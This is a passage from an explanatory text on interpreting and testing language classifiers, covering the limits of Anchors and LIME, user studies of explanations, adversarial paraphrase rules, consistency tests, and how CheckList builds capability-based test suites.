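Anchors become unwieldy when a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the income model gave a man a probability of only 0.57 of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his record flipped the prediction, so the anchor needed nine of his twelve attributes. A reader can tell from the length that the case is borderline, but the rule applies to hardly anyone else. The researchers concede that LIME may be preferable here. Conversely, the search may return an empty rule when a model gives nearly everything the same label, according to the documentation of Alibi, an open-source explanation library.

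Two anchors may also apply to the same input and predict different labels. This can't happen often with tabular data if the program measures both rules on the same records. At least one rule is wrong on every record that both cover, so if each has a precision of 95%, the overlap can be at most 5% of the records the first rule covers plus 5% of those the second covers. This limit doesn't apply to text, because the program measures each rule on variations of a different sentence.

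The most serious objection is that an anchor's precision depends on how the program generates those variations. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) translated models made of decision trees into logical formulas. A solver could then search all possible inputs for a counterexample to each anchor, an input that meets the rule but gets another label. It found one for 80.5% of anchors on the income data, 99.4% on the re-arrest data and 3.0% on the loan data.

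One of their examples is a small model that classifies animals. For a pit viper, the anchor for "reptile" was no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A rule without exceptions needed six conditions, including a tail and no legs.

This test is much stricter than the one Anchors was designed to meet. A rule with 95% precision may have exceptions, but in this test a single exception is enough to fail, even if no real person has that combination of attributes. The toad is harder to dismiss because it was in the original data. The results do refute the 2018 paper's informal definition if it is read literally, because it says that changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) makes the same argument from that sentence.

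In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues estimated how common the exceptions are. They used a simple type of neural network for which a program can estimate how many of all possible inputs meet a rule and keep the label. Anchors reported a precision of about 0.99 for its rules. The precision calculated over all combinations of attributes differed from this by an average of 0.34 for the income data, 0.25 for the re-arrest data and 0.13 for the loan data. When they counted only inputs that shared at least half of the attributes outside the rule with the original input, the gaps were 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

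A rule's precision depends on which cases are counted, so neither figure is the true one. Counting every combination equally gives a lot of weight to people who don't exist, while Anchors fills in the other attributes from real records. The Anchors figure is therefore better for judging how the model treats ordinary applicants, but it isn't reliable for unusual ones.

### What Anchors does with text

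To make variations of a text, Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing words with similar words of the same part of speech, so that the results read like sentences. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found that the released code instead replaces each word outside the rule, by default with probability 1/2, by a placeholder for an unknown word. The code also looks for the shortest rule rather than the one with the largest coverage. They then worked out mathematically which rules the method should choose for simple classifiers, assuming it could check every possible rule.

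The 0.95 precision threshold can produce arbitrary explanations. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is correctly "very" and "good". But if "very" occurs several times, then under the rule "contains 'good'" the label changes only if every "very" is removed. With four occurrences, this happens with probability 1/2⁴, or 6.25%, so the rule's precision is 93.75%, which is below the threshold. With five, the probability is about 3.1% and the precision is 96.9%, so "good" alone becomes the anchor, even though the classifier still needs "very". Lopardo and colleagues saw the same behavior in experiments with the released software, with some random variation.

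Their results are more reassuring for linear classifiers, which add up a score for each word. Anchors should take words in order of how much they add to the score, until the rule is precise enough. For such a classifier, an anchor is therefore close to a feature attribution cut off at that point, with a statement of how far it applies.

In practice, the match depended on how confident the classifier was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the anchors and the predicted words was 0.69 for restaurant reviews but only 0.35 and 0.32 for two collections of longer reviews. It rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 for classifications with a probability below 0.75. When a classifier is very confident, many different short rules are precise enough, and the software picks one almost at random. A reader who sees that rule may think it is the only sufficient reason for the classification. Lopardo and colleagues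 saw a similar pattern in neural networks, where the anchors tended to contain the words to which the output was most sensitive.

They also proved that a complete search would never include a word in an anchor if the classifier ignores it, but the released software sometimes does. In one of their tests, "indie" appeared in a few anchors although the classifier ignored it.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

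*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), presented at the same conference where CheckList won its award, reported a less favorable result for LIME and Anchors. Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations make a model more simulatable, meaning that a person can better predict its output. They compared LIME and Anchors with three other methods: a prototype method, which shows a similar known example; a decision-boundary method, which changes the input step by step until the label flips; and a method that combines the other four.

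The subjects were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with single sentences from film reviews and others with the income data, and each took two kinds of test.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted its output on an edited version of the input. They answered the same question again after seeing an explanation of the original prediction.

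Hase and Bansal took two further precautions that the Anchors study had not. They chose inputs so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, because otherwise people could do well by working out the correct answer themselves and assuming the model agreed. They also required an answer to every question. The table shows accuracy before explanations and the change afterwards, in percentage points. Its last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

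| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on the income data (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) produced statistically significant improvements. With 20 comparisons, one such result would be likely by chance alone. The margins of error were wide, about 8 to 13 points either way, so the study doesn't show that anchors are useless, but it makes a large benefit on text unlikely for either anchors or LIME.

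An anchor is a sufficient condition for a prediction, but predicting when the label will change requires knowing what is necessary. Better sampling would not fix this limitation. In one test item, the model labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". When "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed, the model labeled the sentence negative. People who had seen the anchor couldn't have predicted this from it, because a rule about sentences with "bittersweet" doesn't cover a sentence without it. LIME did no better on this item, since it gave tiny weights to all five words in its explanation, including the three that changed.

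The subjects also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, from 1 to 7. LIME averaged 4.8 on text and 5.4 on the income data, and Anchors averaged 3.9 and 5.0. People who rated an explanation higher were not detectably better at predicting the model. This suggests giving little weight to stated preferences, such as those of the 21 out of 26 students in the Anchors study who said they preferred anchors. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested five tools, including LIME and Anchors, with 818 non-experts. People trusted biased models less when they understood them better, so a drop in trust can be a sign that an explanation worked.

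### Why the two studies differ

The option to say "I don't know" probably explains much of the difference. Anchors are designed to tell people when not to answer, and the 2018 study measured precision only on the answers people gave, which favored anchors. Hase and Bansal removed the option because they thought it favored very narrow explanations. By a rough calculation, if the students in the 2018 study had flipped a coin for every income or re-arrest case they declined, anchors would have beaten LIME after one explanation on the income data and after two on the re-arrest data, and lost the other two comparisons. That draw is much closer to what Hase and Bansal found than the 2018 study's clear victory for anchors.

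Memory may also have played a part. The students in 2018 had one or two explanations to remember, while those in the forward test had 16 and couldn't look back at them, which some complained was difficult. Hase and Bansal also didn't use submodular pick to choose the examples, and they acknowledge that LIME and Anchors might have done better with it. The 2018 study tested people on tables and questions about photographs, not on sentiment, even though "not bad" was its leading example.

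Such disagreements are common in this field. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites one in which people trusted rules more than examples when making real decisions, but less when doing a simpler proxy task.

Anchors seem to make people more careful. With anchors, people make fewer confident mistakes when they are free not to answer, but there is little evidence that anchors help anyone predict what a language classifier will do with an arbitrary new sentence. Anchors also revealed some errors, such as the rule that "What" leads to "dog", which a person could immediately see was absurd. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin next wrote programs to look for errors directly.

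## Paraphrase and consistency tests: searching for errors

Methods such as LIME and Anchors explain a model's predictions on existing data. If a model answers every question in a collection correctly but would fail on slightly different wordings, explaining its answers won't reveal the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues, who had developed both methods, gave this reason for changing course in 2018. They wrote that such methods "provide no mechanism to detect oversensitivity bugs", which are cases where a model gives different outputs for inputs that mean almost the same thing.

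LIME and Anchors vary the input without checking that its meaning stays the same, so a changed output doesn't count as an error. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin next built a search program that generates only variations that shouldn't change the answer, so it can find errors on sentences that appear in no dataset.

Deciding which sentences mean the same thing is the hard part. A program can change every pixel in a photograph by an amount too small to see, but adding one word to a sentence may leave its meaning unchanged or, as with "not", reverse it.

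### Scoring a paraphrase

The program makes paraphrases by translating a sentence into Portuguese and French and then back into English. The translation systems assign a probability P(x′|x) to each sentence x′ that translating x and back could produce. A high probability suggests that x′ is close in meaning to x and is natural English.

These probabilities aren't comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to share the probability among them. The researchers therefore divide by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

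S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

For example, suppose one question comes back unchanged with probability 0.02, and a good paraphrase of it also has probability 0.02. A second question has few paraphrases, so it comes back unchanged with probability 0.40, and a clumsy version of it has probability 0.04. The clumsy version has a higher raw probability than the good paraphrase, but its score S is only 0.1, while the good paraphrase scores 1.

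The researchers asked crowd workers which paraphrases kept the original meaning, then set the cutoff at 0.0008, the value that best separated those paraphrases from the rest. This cutoff is lenient, because a paraphrase can be a thousand times less likely than the original sentence and still pass.

The program runs the model on one paraphrase after another until the output changes or the scores fall below the cutoff. The experiments started only from inputs the model had gotten right, so any change was a mistake. Given a photograph, one model answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" to "What colour is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?" It also answered "green" to "How color is tray?", but that error is of little use to a developer because the question is ungrammatical.

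### From paraphrases to rules

A list of several thousand such failures would be as tiresome to read as several thousand LIME explanations. The program therefore turns them into search-and-replace rules:

1. It finds the shortest run of words that differs between the original and the paraphrase, such as "What" and "Which" in "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?"
2. It proposes several rules from this difference. Some include a neighboring word ("What color" to "Which color"), and some replace a word by its part of speech ("What" plus a noun to "Which" plus the same noun).
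3. It discards rules that don't preserve meaning, by the score S, in at least 90% of cases. "What" to "Which" fails because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?"
4. It selects a small set of rules that together cause many mistakes.
5. A person reviews the set and rejects any rule that changes the meaning.

In step 4, the program looks for the set R, with no more rules than a person is willing to read, that maximizes

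Σₓ max over r in R of [ S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)) ]

Here r(x) is the sentence after rule r changes it. SEA ("semantically equivalent adversary") is 1 if the changed sentence passes the cutoff and gets a different output, and 0 otherwise. Each input counts only once, through its best rule, so a rule that changes the same predictions as an earlier one adds nothing. The program picks rules greedily, as LIME's submodular pick does with explanations.

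Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a system that answers questions about a paragraph, another that answers questions about photographs, and a sentiment classifier for film reviews. The table's last column shows the share of the model's correct predictions that became wrong, which they call flips.

| Task | Rule | Example after the change | Output before and after | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
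| Paragraphs | "What is" to "What's" (also "who") | What's the oncorhynchus also called? | chum salmon, keta | 1% |
| Paragraphs | "?" to "??" | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km, more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
| Photographs | "What" + noun to "Which" + noun | Which color is the jet? | gray, white | 3.9% |
| Photographs | "color" to "colour" | What colour is the tray? | pink, green | 2.2% |
| Reviews | "movie" to "film" | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | negative, positive | 2% |
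| Reviews | "is" to "was" | Ray Charles was legendary. | positive, negative | 4% |

Some rules revealed gaps in the training data. For the system that answered questions about photographs, every training question began with one of six words, and "Which" was not among them. Four rules together turned more than 10% of this system's correct answers into wrong ones.

A flip rate doesn't show how many inputs the rule applied to, as Nie (2019) points out in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a Stanford reading group's review of the paper. If only 2.2% of the questions contained "color", a 2.2% flip rate would mean that the British spelling changed the model's answer to every one of them. The rate depends on which questions were tested, so the same model could do much worse with British users.

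### Crowd workers and experts

To test whether people could do this without the program, the researchers took 100 correct predictions from each of two tasks, one involving photographs and the other reviews. Three crowd workers per prediction each had ten attempts to reword the input so that the output changed, and saw immediately whether they had succeeded. In a second condition, the program supplied its highest-scoring adversary, and in a third, workers chose the best of the program's top five. Other workers then rated how close each result was in meaning to the original. The table gives the share of cases that produced an acceptable adversary, calculated from the published counts.

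| Task | People | Program | Program suggests, people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 34% | 36% | 45% |
| Reviews | 25% | 26% | 33% |

The program alone did about as well as people, and the combination did better than either. People and the program also found different errors. People restructured sentences ("Where is the blue van?" became "What is the blue van's location?"), while the program made small edits, averaging 6.2 characters on the photograph questions compared with 18.1 for people. The small edits may have helped the program in the ratings. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) notes that people tend to rate sentences as similar when they share many words, even if the meanings differ.

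The second comparison, about rules, involved 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing. They wrote up to ten search-and-replace rules per task, trying to cause as many mistakes as possible without changing the meaning, and saw immediately how many mistakes each rule caused. Then they reviewed 20 of the program's rules and kept up to ten that they thought preserved the meaning.

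| Task | Flips, experts' own rules | Flips, program's rules they accepted | Minutes writing | Minutes reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3.0% | 14.2% | 16.9 | 10.1 |
| Reviews | 3.3% | 10.9% | 12.9 | 5.4 |

Each expert judged both sets of rules by the same standard, so the program's three- to fivefold lead is convincing. Its advantage was that it could try thousands of paraphrases, which is the reason to use a program. Nie's group objected that the "experts" on meaning should have been linguists.

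The experiment also shows that the program's rules needed human review. On average, the experts accepted 17.3 of the 20 rules for reviews but only 8.7 of the 20 for photographs, although every rule had passed the 90% filter. The score S penalized changed prepositions too lightly. One rule that passed on this score turned "What are the planes parked on?" into "What are the planes parked?", and another produced "Where is the water bottles?" Translation also tends to keep sentence structure and worked badly on long texts, so the method was limited to small changes in single sentences.

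### Rewording and newer models

The models in these experiments are long obsolete, but language models still react to rewording. How much they react depends on what one counts.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, on paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks for preserved meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but the answers to up to 23% of individual questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes largely canceled out in the average.

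Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected format. When they varied the instructions around the same science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. This is a good reason to distrust large swings in average scores, but results on single questions were still unstable. Human graders in the same study found that 27% of questions got a mixture of right and wrong answers across 12 versions of the instructions.

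Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a language model to write harmful paraphrases by rewarding it for rewording factual questions so that the meaning stayed the same but another model answered wrongly. When GPT-5 (released in 2025) saw one such rewording of each question it had previously answered correctly, it got 4.5% to 9.9% of them wrong. With five rewordings of each question, at least one produced an error on 12% to 26% of the questions. Some of these errors may be ordinary variation between runs, and a language model rather than a person judged whether the rewordings kept the meaning.

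Worst-case figures like the last one can look alarming even when a model is only occasionally wrong. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report that Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school math problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% when it also had to get every rewording right. The study as a whole used about 20 rewordings per problem. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each of 20 rewordings would get all of them right for only 36% of problems.

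The best models of late 2026 are more consistent but still make mistakes. On the very easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), the top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer four related questions correctly.

### Questions that follow from an answer

A model can also contradict itself across questions that have different answers. In *Are Red Roses Red?* (2019), Ribeiro and colleagues describe a system that correctly counted one bird in a photograph. It then answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?" Held-out accuracy would record only the correct count.

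Their program takes a question and its correct answer and derives new questions whose answers must follow from that pair. For questions about photographs, it makes three kinds of new question, all with yes-or-no answers. The last column gives the share of questions in the original dataset for which the rules can produce each kind.

| Kind | From "What room is this? Bathroom" | Answer | Share of data |
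|---|---|---|---|
| Logical equivalence | Is this a bathroom? | Yes | 56.8% |
| Necessary condition | Is there a bathroom in the picture? | Yes | 50.2% |
| Mutual exclusion | Is this a kitchen? | No | 34.6% |

A grammatical parser finds the subject and object so the program can rearrange the sentence, and a dictionary database supplies alternative words such as "kitchen". For questions about a paragraph, the program can't ask yes-or-no questions because the answer has to be a phrase from the paragraph. It turns the original question and answer into a statement, then asks about another part of that statement. For example, "When did Zhenjin die? 1285" becomes "Who died in 1285?" One system answered the first question correctly but answered the second with "Kublai", Zhenjin's father.

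The researchers used crowd workers to check that the new answers follow from the original questions and answers. Workers saw only the original question and answer, without the photograph or paragraph, and could decline to answer the new question. They answered 99% of the new questions about photographs and 95% of those about paragraphs, and were right 97% of the time on both. As a control, the researchers also asked unrelated questions about the same photographs and paragraphs. Workers answered only 13% and 4% of these, so they were not simply guessing. In a separate check, workers rated the machine-made questions almost as highly as the original ones for grammar and naturalness, although a random sample includes some awkward wording, such as "Is the area on the top of the clock tower?"

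Consistency here is the share of derived questions that a model answers correctly, counting only those derived from questions it got right. None of the seven models averaged more than 75%. The results for the three photograph models were:

| Measure | SAAA | BAN | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 61.5% | 64.5% | 65.2% |
| Consistency, necessary condition | 90.2% | 87.3% | 92.0% |
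| Consistency, equivalence | 76.6% | 73.1% | 81.2% |
| Consistency, exclusion | 42.3% | 50.4% | 42.8% |
| Consistency, average | 72.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |

The right answer is "yes" for two of the three kinds, so a program that always answered "yes" would score about 76%, by a rough calculation from the shares of data above. That is slightly higher than the average for any of the three models.

The models did worst when the original answer was a number *n* and the derived question asked about *n* + 1, as in "Are there 2 birds?" when there is one. Guessing would score 50%, but SAAA scored 35.3%, BAN 32.2%, and Count, which has a component built for counting, 22.4%. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the cause is the training data, where 12.3% of the answers contained numbers but only 0.3% of the questions did. If so, the models had learned to answer with numbers but not to check a number given in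 the question.

### Training on the tests

Both papers also tried to repair the models by adding the program's output to the training data. In 2018, the researchers took the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted (4 for photographs and 16 for reviews), applied them to the training texts, and retrained the models. They then applied the same rules to held-out inputs that the models got right. The rules caused errors on 12.6% of these inputs for each task before retraining, and on 1.4% for photographs and 3.4% for reviews afterwards. Accuracy on the unaltered held-out data hardly changed.

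This shows that retraining fixed the listed bugs, but not whether the models became less sensitive to rewording in general, because the same rules produced both the training examples and the test.

The 2019 paper included the missing comparison. Besides testing on held-out machine-generated questions, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to write questions that followed from a given question and answer. They collected 3,277 for photographs and 1,027 for paragraphs. The table shows consistency before and after retraining. The first three models answer questions about photographs, and the other four answer questions about paragraphs.

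| Model | Machine-made questions | Questions written by people |
|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 72.7% to 94.4% | 73.0% to 75.6% |
| Count | 75.0% to 94.1% | 73.8% to 77.3% |
| BAN | 72.4% to 95.0% | 72.3% to 77.9% |
| BiDAF | 72.1% to 79.1% | 68.2% to 70.9% |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 72.9% to 81.2% | 70.7% to 70.6% |
| R-Net | 70.9% to 79.8% | 66.5% to 68.1% |
| Mnemonic Reader | 72.2% to 81.5% | 68.7% to 73.9% |

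Before retraining, SAAA scored almost the same on machine-made questions as on questions written by people, so the machine-made test was a good stand-in for the human one. Retraining eliminated about four fifths of SAAA's errors on machine-made questions but only about a tenth of its errors on human-written ones. The machine-made test was therefore no longer a good stand-in, and anyone who saw only its result would have thought the problem nearly solved.

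The model hadn't just memorized "yes" as the answer to such questions. By the same rough weighting as before, SAAA could average 94.4% only if it got at least 77% of the exclusion questions right, up from 42.3%. "Is this a bathroom?" and "Is this a kitchen?" have the same form, so telling them apart requires looking at the picture. SAAA had learned a real but narrow skill, and it also improved from 59.3% to 64.7% on the consistency measure of GQA, a dataset whose implied questions come from rules written by others.

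One reason for the gap is that people wrote kinds of question that the rules never produce. They used words for numbers, comparisons such as "more" and "less", and common sense, such as deriving "Do the buses have 2 levels?" from the answer "double decker". Phrasing also matters, because a similar gap appears when people and the program write the same kinds of question. For *IQ-VQA* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), people wrote roughly 31,000 implied questions of the program's three kinds. After fine-tuning on machine-made questions, a model called BUTD rose from 65.3% to 93.1% on the machine's test and from 67.1% to 74.2% on the human one, which left its two scores about 19 points apart, as SAAA's were.

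Goel and colleagues also trained BUTD by a different method, and that version scored 88.1% on the machine-made questions and 74.4% on the human-written ones. The two methods differed by five points on the machine-made questions, but the higher-scoring version had no advantage on the human-written ones. Once a model has trained on a program's output, its score on more of that output is a poor guide even for choosing between two versions of the model.

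Testing the retrained model on questions made by the same program has the same weakness as testing a classifier on held-out posts from the newsgroup archive it was trained on. The machine-made questions are still useful after retraining for checking that an old bug hasn't returned, much as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code. Measuring whether a model has become more consistent requires questions from another source. The same problem arose when researchers trained models on CheckList's tests.

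Larger models still give inconsistent answers. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that accepts images, correctly counted the blocks of every color for 3.0% of objects before training and 68.6% after. When asked which colors were most common in the same kind of picture, the trained model was right only 35.0% of the time, compared with 74.2% when the researchers gave it its own counts as text. Training had taught it to count blocks, but it didn't use the counts to work out which colors were most common.

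Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that adding examples can introduce new biases and can never cover every implication. Some of the crowd workers' questions, for example, contained negations, which none of the program's rules produce, and all the models were very inconsistent on them. A person had to think of testing negation. CheckList, which came out a year later, starts by having people list the abilities they want to test.

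## How CheckList builds its tests

By 2019, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had written one program that detects rewording errors and another that detects contradictions, and neither could detect anything else. In their conference talk on CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues say that writing more papers to find out whether a model works is a lot of work and produces no insights that carry over between models. CheckList is a general procedure for deciding what to test. The tester draws a matrix with a row for each language capability and a column for each of three test types, then fills in the cells. A test is a set of cases plus an expectation about the model's outputs. One cell can hold several tests, or none if the combination makes no sense for the task.

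### The rows: ten capabilities

Programmers usually test the parts of a program separately. But a modern language model has no separate part for negation or for names, because training shapes the whole model at once. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore organize tests by capability, and suggest testing at least the ten below. The examples come from the three tasks they tried: labeling sentiment, deciding whether two questions are duplicates, and answering questions about a short passage.

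| Capability | What it covers | Example of correct behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | Words that matter for the task | "This was a good flight" is positive |
| Taxonomy | Synonyms, antonyms and categories | Becoming "more optimistic" means becoming "less pessimistic" |
| Robustness | Typos and irrelevant changes | "no thakns" gets the same label as "no thanks" |
| Named entities | People and places | A different city doesn't change the sentiment |
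| Fairness | Equal treatment of social groups | "I am a black woman" is neutral |
| Temporal | The order of events | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive |
| Negation | "Not" and its relatives | "This aircraft is not private" is neutral |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | If Melissa and Antonio are friends and "he is a journalist", the journalist is Antonio |
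| Semantic role labeling | Who does what to whom | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" duplicates "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" |
| Logic | Symmetry and consistency | If question A duplicates B, then B duplicates A |

The capabilities apply to most tasks, but the correct behavior depends on the task. For example, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in a tweet shouldn't change its sentiment, but making the same replacement in only one of two duplicate questions means they are no longer duplicates.

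The list is mainly a reminder. A tester who works through these rows is less likely to forget negation, which the 2019 program's rules left out. The list isn't exhaustive (it has no row for sarcasm), and Ribeiro and colleagues tell users to add capabilities that matter for their own task.

### The columns: three kinds of expectation

In the definitions below, f(x) is the label a sentiment model gives to text x, p(x) is the probability it gives to "positive", and x′ is a changed version of x.

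- A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of short, simple texts for which the tester states the acceptable label or labels. A case passes if f(x) is one of them.
- In an invariance test (INV), the tester makes a change that shouldn't affect the label. A case fails if f(x′) differs from f(x) and p(x′) also differs from p(x) by more than 0.1.
- In a directional expectation test (DIR), the tester makes a change that should push the output a certain way. If the tester adds a negative phrase, the case passes as long as p(x′) ≤ p(x) + 0.1. For a positive phrase, the condition is p(x′) ≥ p(x) − 0.1. The expectation can also be a particular label, such as "not duplicates" for the questions about England and Turkey.

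Minimum functionality tests (MFTs) resemble the unit tests that programmers write for small pieces of code, while invariance and directional expectation tests come from metamorphic testing. The tolerance of 0.1 keeps small changes in probability from counting as failures. Without it, a model whose probability fell from 0.34 to 0.33 could fail an invariance test only because the border between "neutral" and "negative" lay between those two values.

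Like other metamorphic tests, INV and DIR tests need no labels, because they compare two outputs of the same model. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on unlabeled tweets to airlines. But a model that classifies every text as neutral with the same probability would pass every INV test and both of the DIR tests above. It would fail any MFT whose expected label is positive or negative, so a suite needs all three test types.

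### Producing hundreds of cases

A tester can write cases from scratch or alter existing texts. Writing from scratch gives more control and lets the tester cover things that are rare in the data, but it is slow, and people run out of ideas. A program that alters texts is harder to write but produces many cases at once. The open-source software described in *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) helps with both.

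CheckList's basic tool is the template, a sentence with slots. It fills the slots with every combination of words from the tester's lists, so lists of 4, 5 and 10 words produce 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 sentences. It also comes with lists of first and last names, cities, countries, nationalities, religions and sexual orientations. The names come from Wikidata, so they overrepresent people with Wikipedia pages.

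For other slots, the software uses RoBERTa, a language model trained to predict missing words. Given "I really ____ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative lists for use in other templates. Sorting is necessary because the suggestions can differ widely in meaning. For example, the first five replacements for "good" in "This is a good movie" are "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult". The tester can skip this step where any word will do, as with the nouns that complete "This is a good ____". Because RoBERTa suggests likely words, suites built this way probably underrepresent rare words and unusual phrasing.

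WordNet, a dictionary database, supplies synonyms and antonyms, but some are unusable. In the talk's example, the candidate antonyms for "bad" in "This is a bad book" include "unregretful". To remove such words, the program can combine the two sources and keep only the WordNet words that RoBERTa rates as plausible in that sentence.

The software has ready-made perturbations that alter existing texts by swapping adjacent letters, expanding or contracting phrases like "is not", changing names and places, and adding or removing negation. Users can also write their own perturbations and expectations. An expectation can return pass, fail or "not applicable", and the software leaves "not applicable" cases out of the failure rate. This is useful when an expectation is conditional. For example, a model that considers question A a duplicate of both B and C should also consider B and C duplicates of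 each other, but the test doesn't apply if the model rejected either of the first two pairs.

Testers can save a suite and run it on another model. The released suites for the three tasks include the test texts in plain files. A user runs a model on them by any means, saves its outputs in another file, and loads that file to get the failure rates. A later package, *checklist plus*, has a function that generates negations. For "I love this movie", its documentation lists "I hate this movie" and "I don't love this movie". These two sentences don't mean the same thing, so a person still has to check the cases.

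### A small suite from start to finish

Suppose a tester is checking a sentiment model for an airline. The model gives each text a probability of being positive, and the tester counts anything between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for two of their models. All the outputs below are invented.

The first test is an MFT for negation, using the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". The tester fills in three lists:

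- NEGATION (4): didn't, don't, can't say I, wouldn't say I
- POS_VERB (5): love, like, enjoy, admire, appreciate
- THING (10): food, flight, service, seat, crew, cabin, plane, pilot, airline, lounge

This produces 200 sentences, such as "I can't say I enjoy the food". The tester labels them all negative, then runs the model on them.

| Negation | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
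| didn't | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| don't | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| can't say I | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| wouldn't say I | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| All | 200 | 94 | 47% |

The model fails 94 of the 200 cases, or 47%. It handles ordinary negation fairly well, failing 8% of the cases with "didn't" or "don't", but it fails 86% of the cases with the two roundabout negations. The overall rate therefore depends on which negations the tester lists, and it doesn't predict how often the model will be wrong about customers' negations. Because the 200 cases contain only four negations, adding more nouns would make the test larger without making it much more informative. In their talk, Ribeiro and colleagues likewise say that the exact rate matters less than whether it is high enough to worry about, which is partly a subjective judgment.

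The second test is an INV test for named entities. The tester collects 150 unlabeled tweets that mention a place, and the program replaces each place name with another.

| Tweet | p before | p after | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great crew on the flight to Chicago → Dallas | 0.95 | 0.72 | positive, positive | Pass |
| Landed in Denver → Boston an hour late | 0.36 | 0.31 | neutral, negative | Pass |
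| Moving to Brazil → Turkey soon | 0.52 | 0.24 | neutral, negative | Fail |

The first tweet passes because its label stays the same, even though the probability falls by 0.23. The second passes because the probability moves by only 0.05. If 18 of the 150 tweets fail, the failure rate is 12%.

The third test is a DIR test for vocabulary. The program adds "You are lame." to the end of 500 tweets, and a case fails if the probability of "positive" rises by more than 0.1. For "My flight leaves at noon", the probability rises from 0.48 to 0.66. The case fails even though both values count as neutral, because an insult should not make the tweet more positive. If 45 tweets fail, the failure rate is 9%. The test is lenient, since a model that ignores the insult passes.

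| Capability | MFT | INV | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | | | 9% |
| Named entities | | 12% | |
| Negation | 47% | | |

Averaging these rates would be a mistake because the result would depend on how many tests the tester had written for each capability. It would also hide where the model fails, which is Ribeiro and colleagues' complaint about held-out accuracy. The tester can use the empty cells to choose what to add next, such as an MFT for vocabulary with the template "I {POS_VERB} the {THING}". If the model classifies those 50 sentences as positive, it handles the verbs correctly, and negation is the likely cause of the 94 failures.

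### Easy cases, one behavior at a time

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that are easy for human readers. When a model fails on a convoluted sentence, its developers can reasonably reply that the sentence was unfair or that people would disagree about it, but they can't say that about "I don't like the food". The talk recommends starting with the basics and moving on to harder tests once the model passes them.

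Testing one behavior at a time makes a failure easier to interpret. A film review that contains "not" usually has many other clues to the critic's opinion, so a model can label it correctly without understanding the negation. A template removes those clues. No test isolates a behavior completely, though, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn in the talk that failing a test doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability the test is named after. The failures on "can't say I", for example, could come from unfamiliarity with the idiom rather than a general problem with negation.

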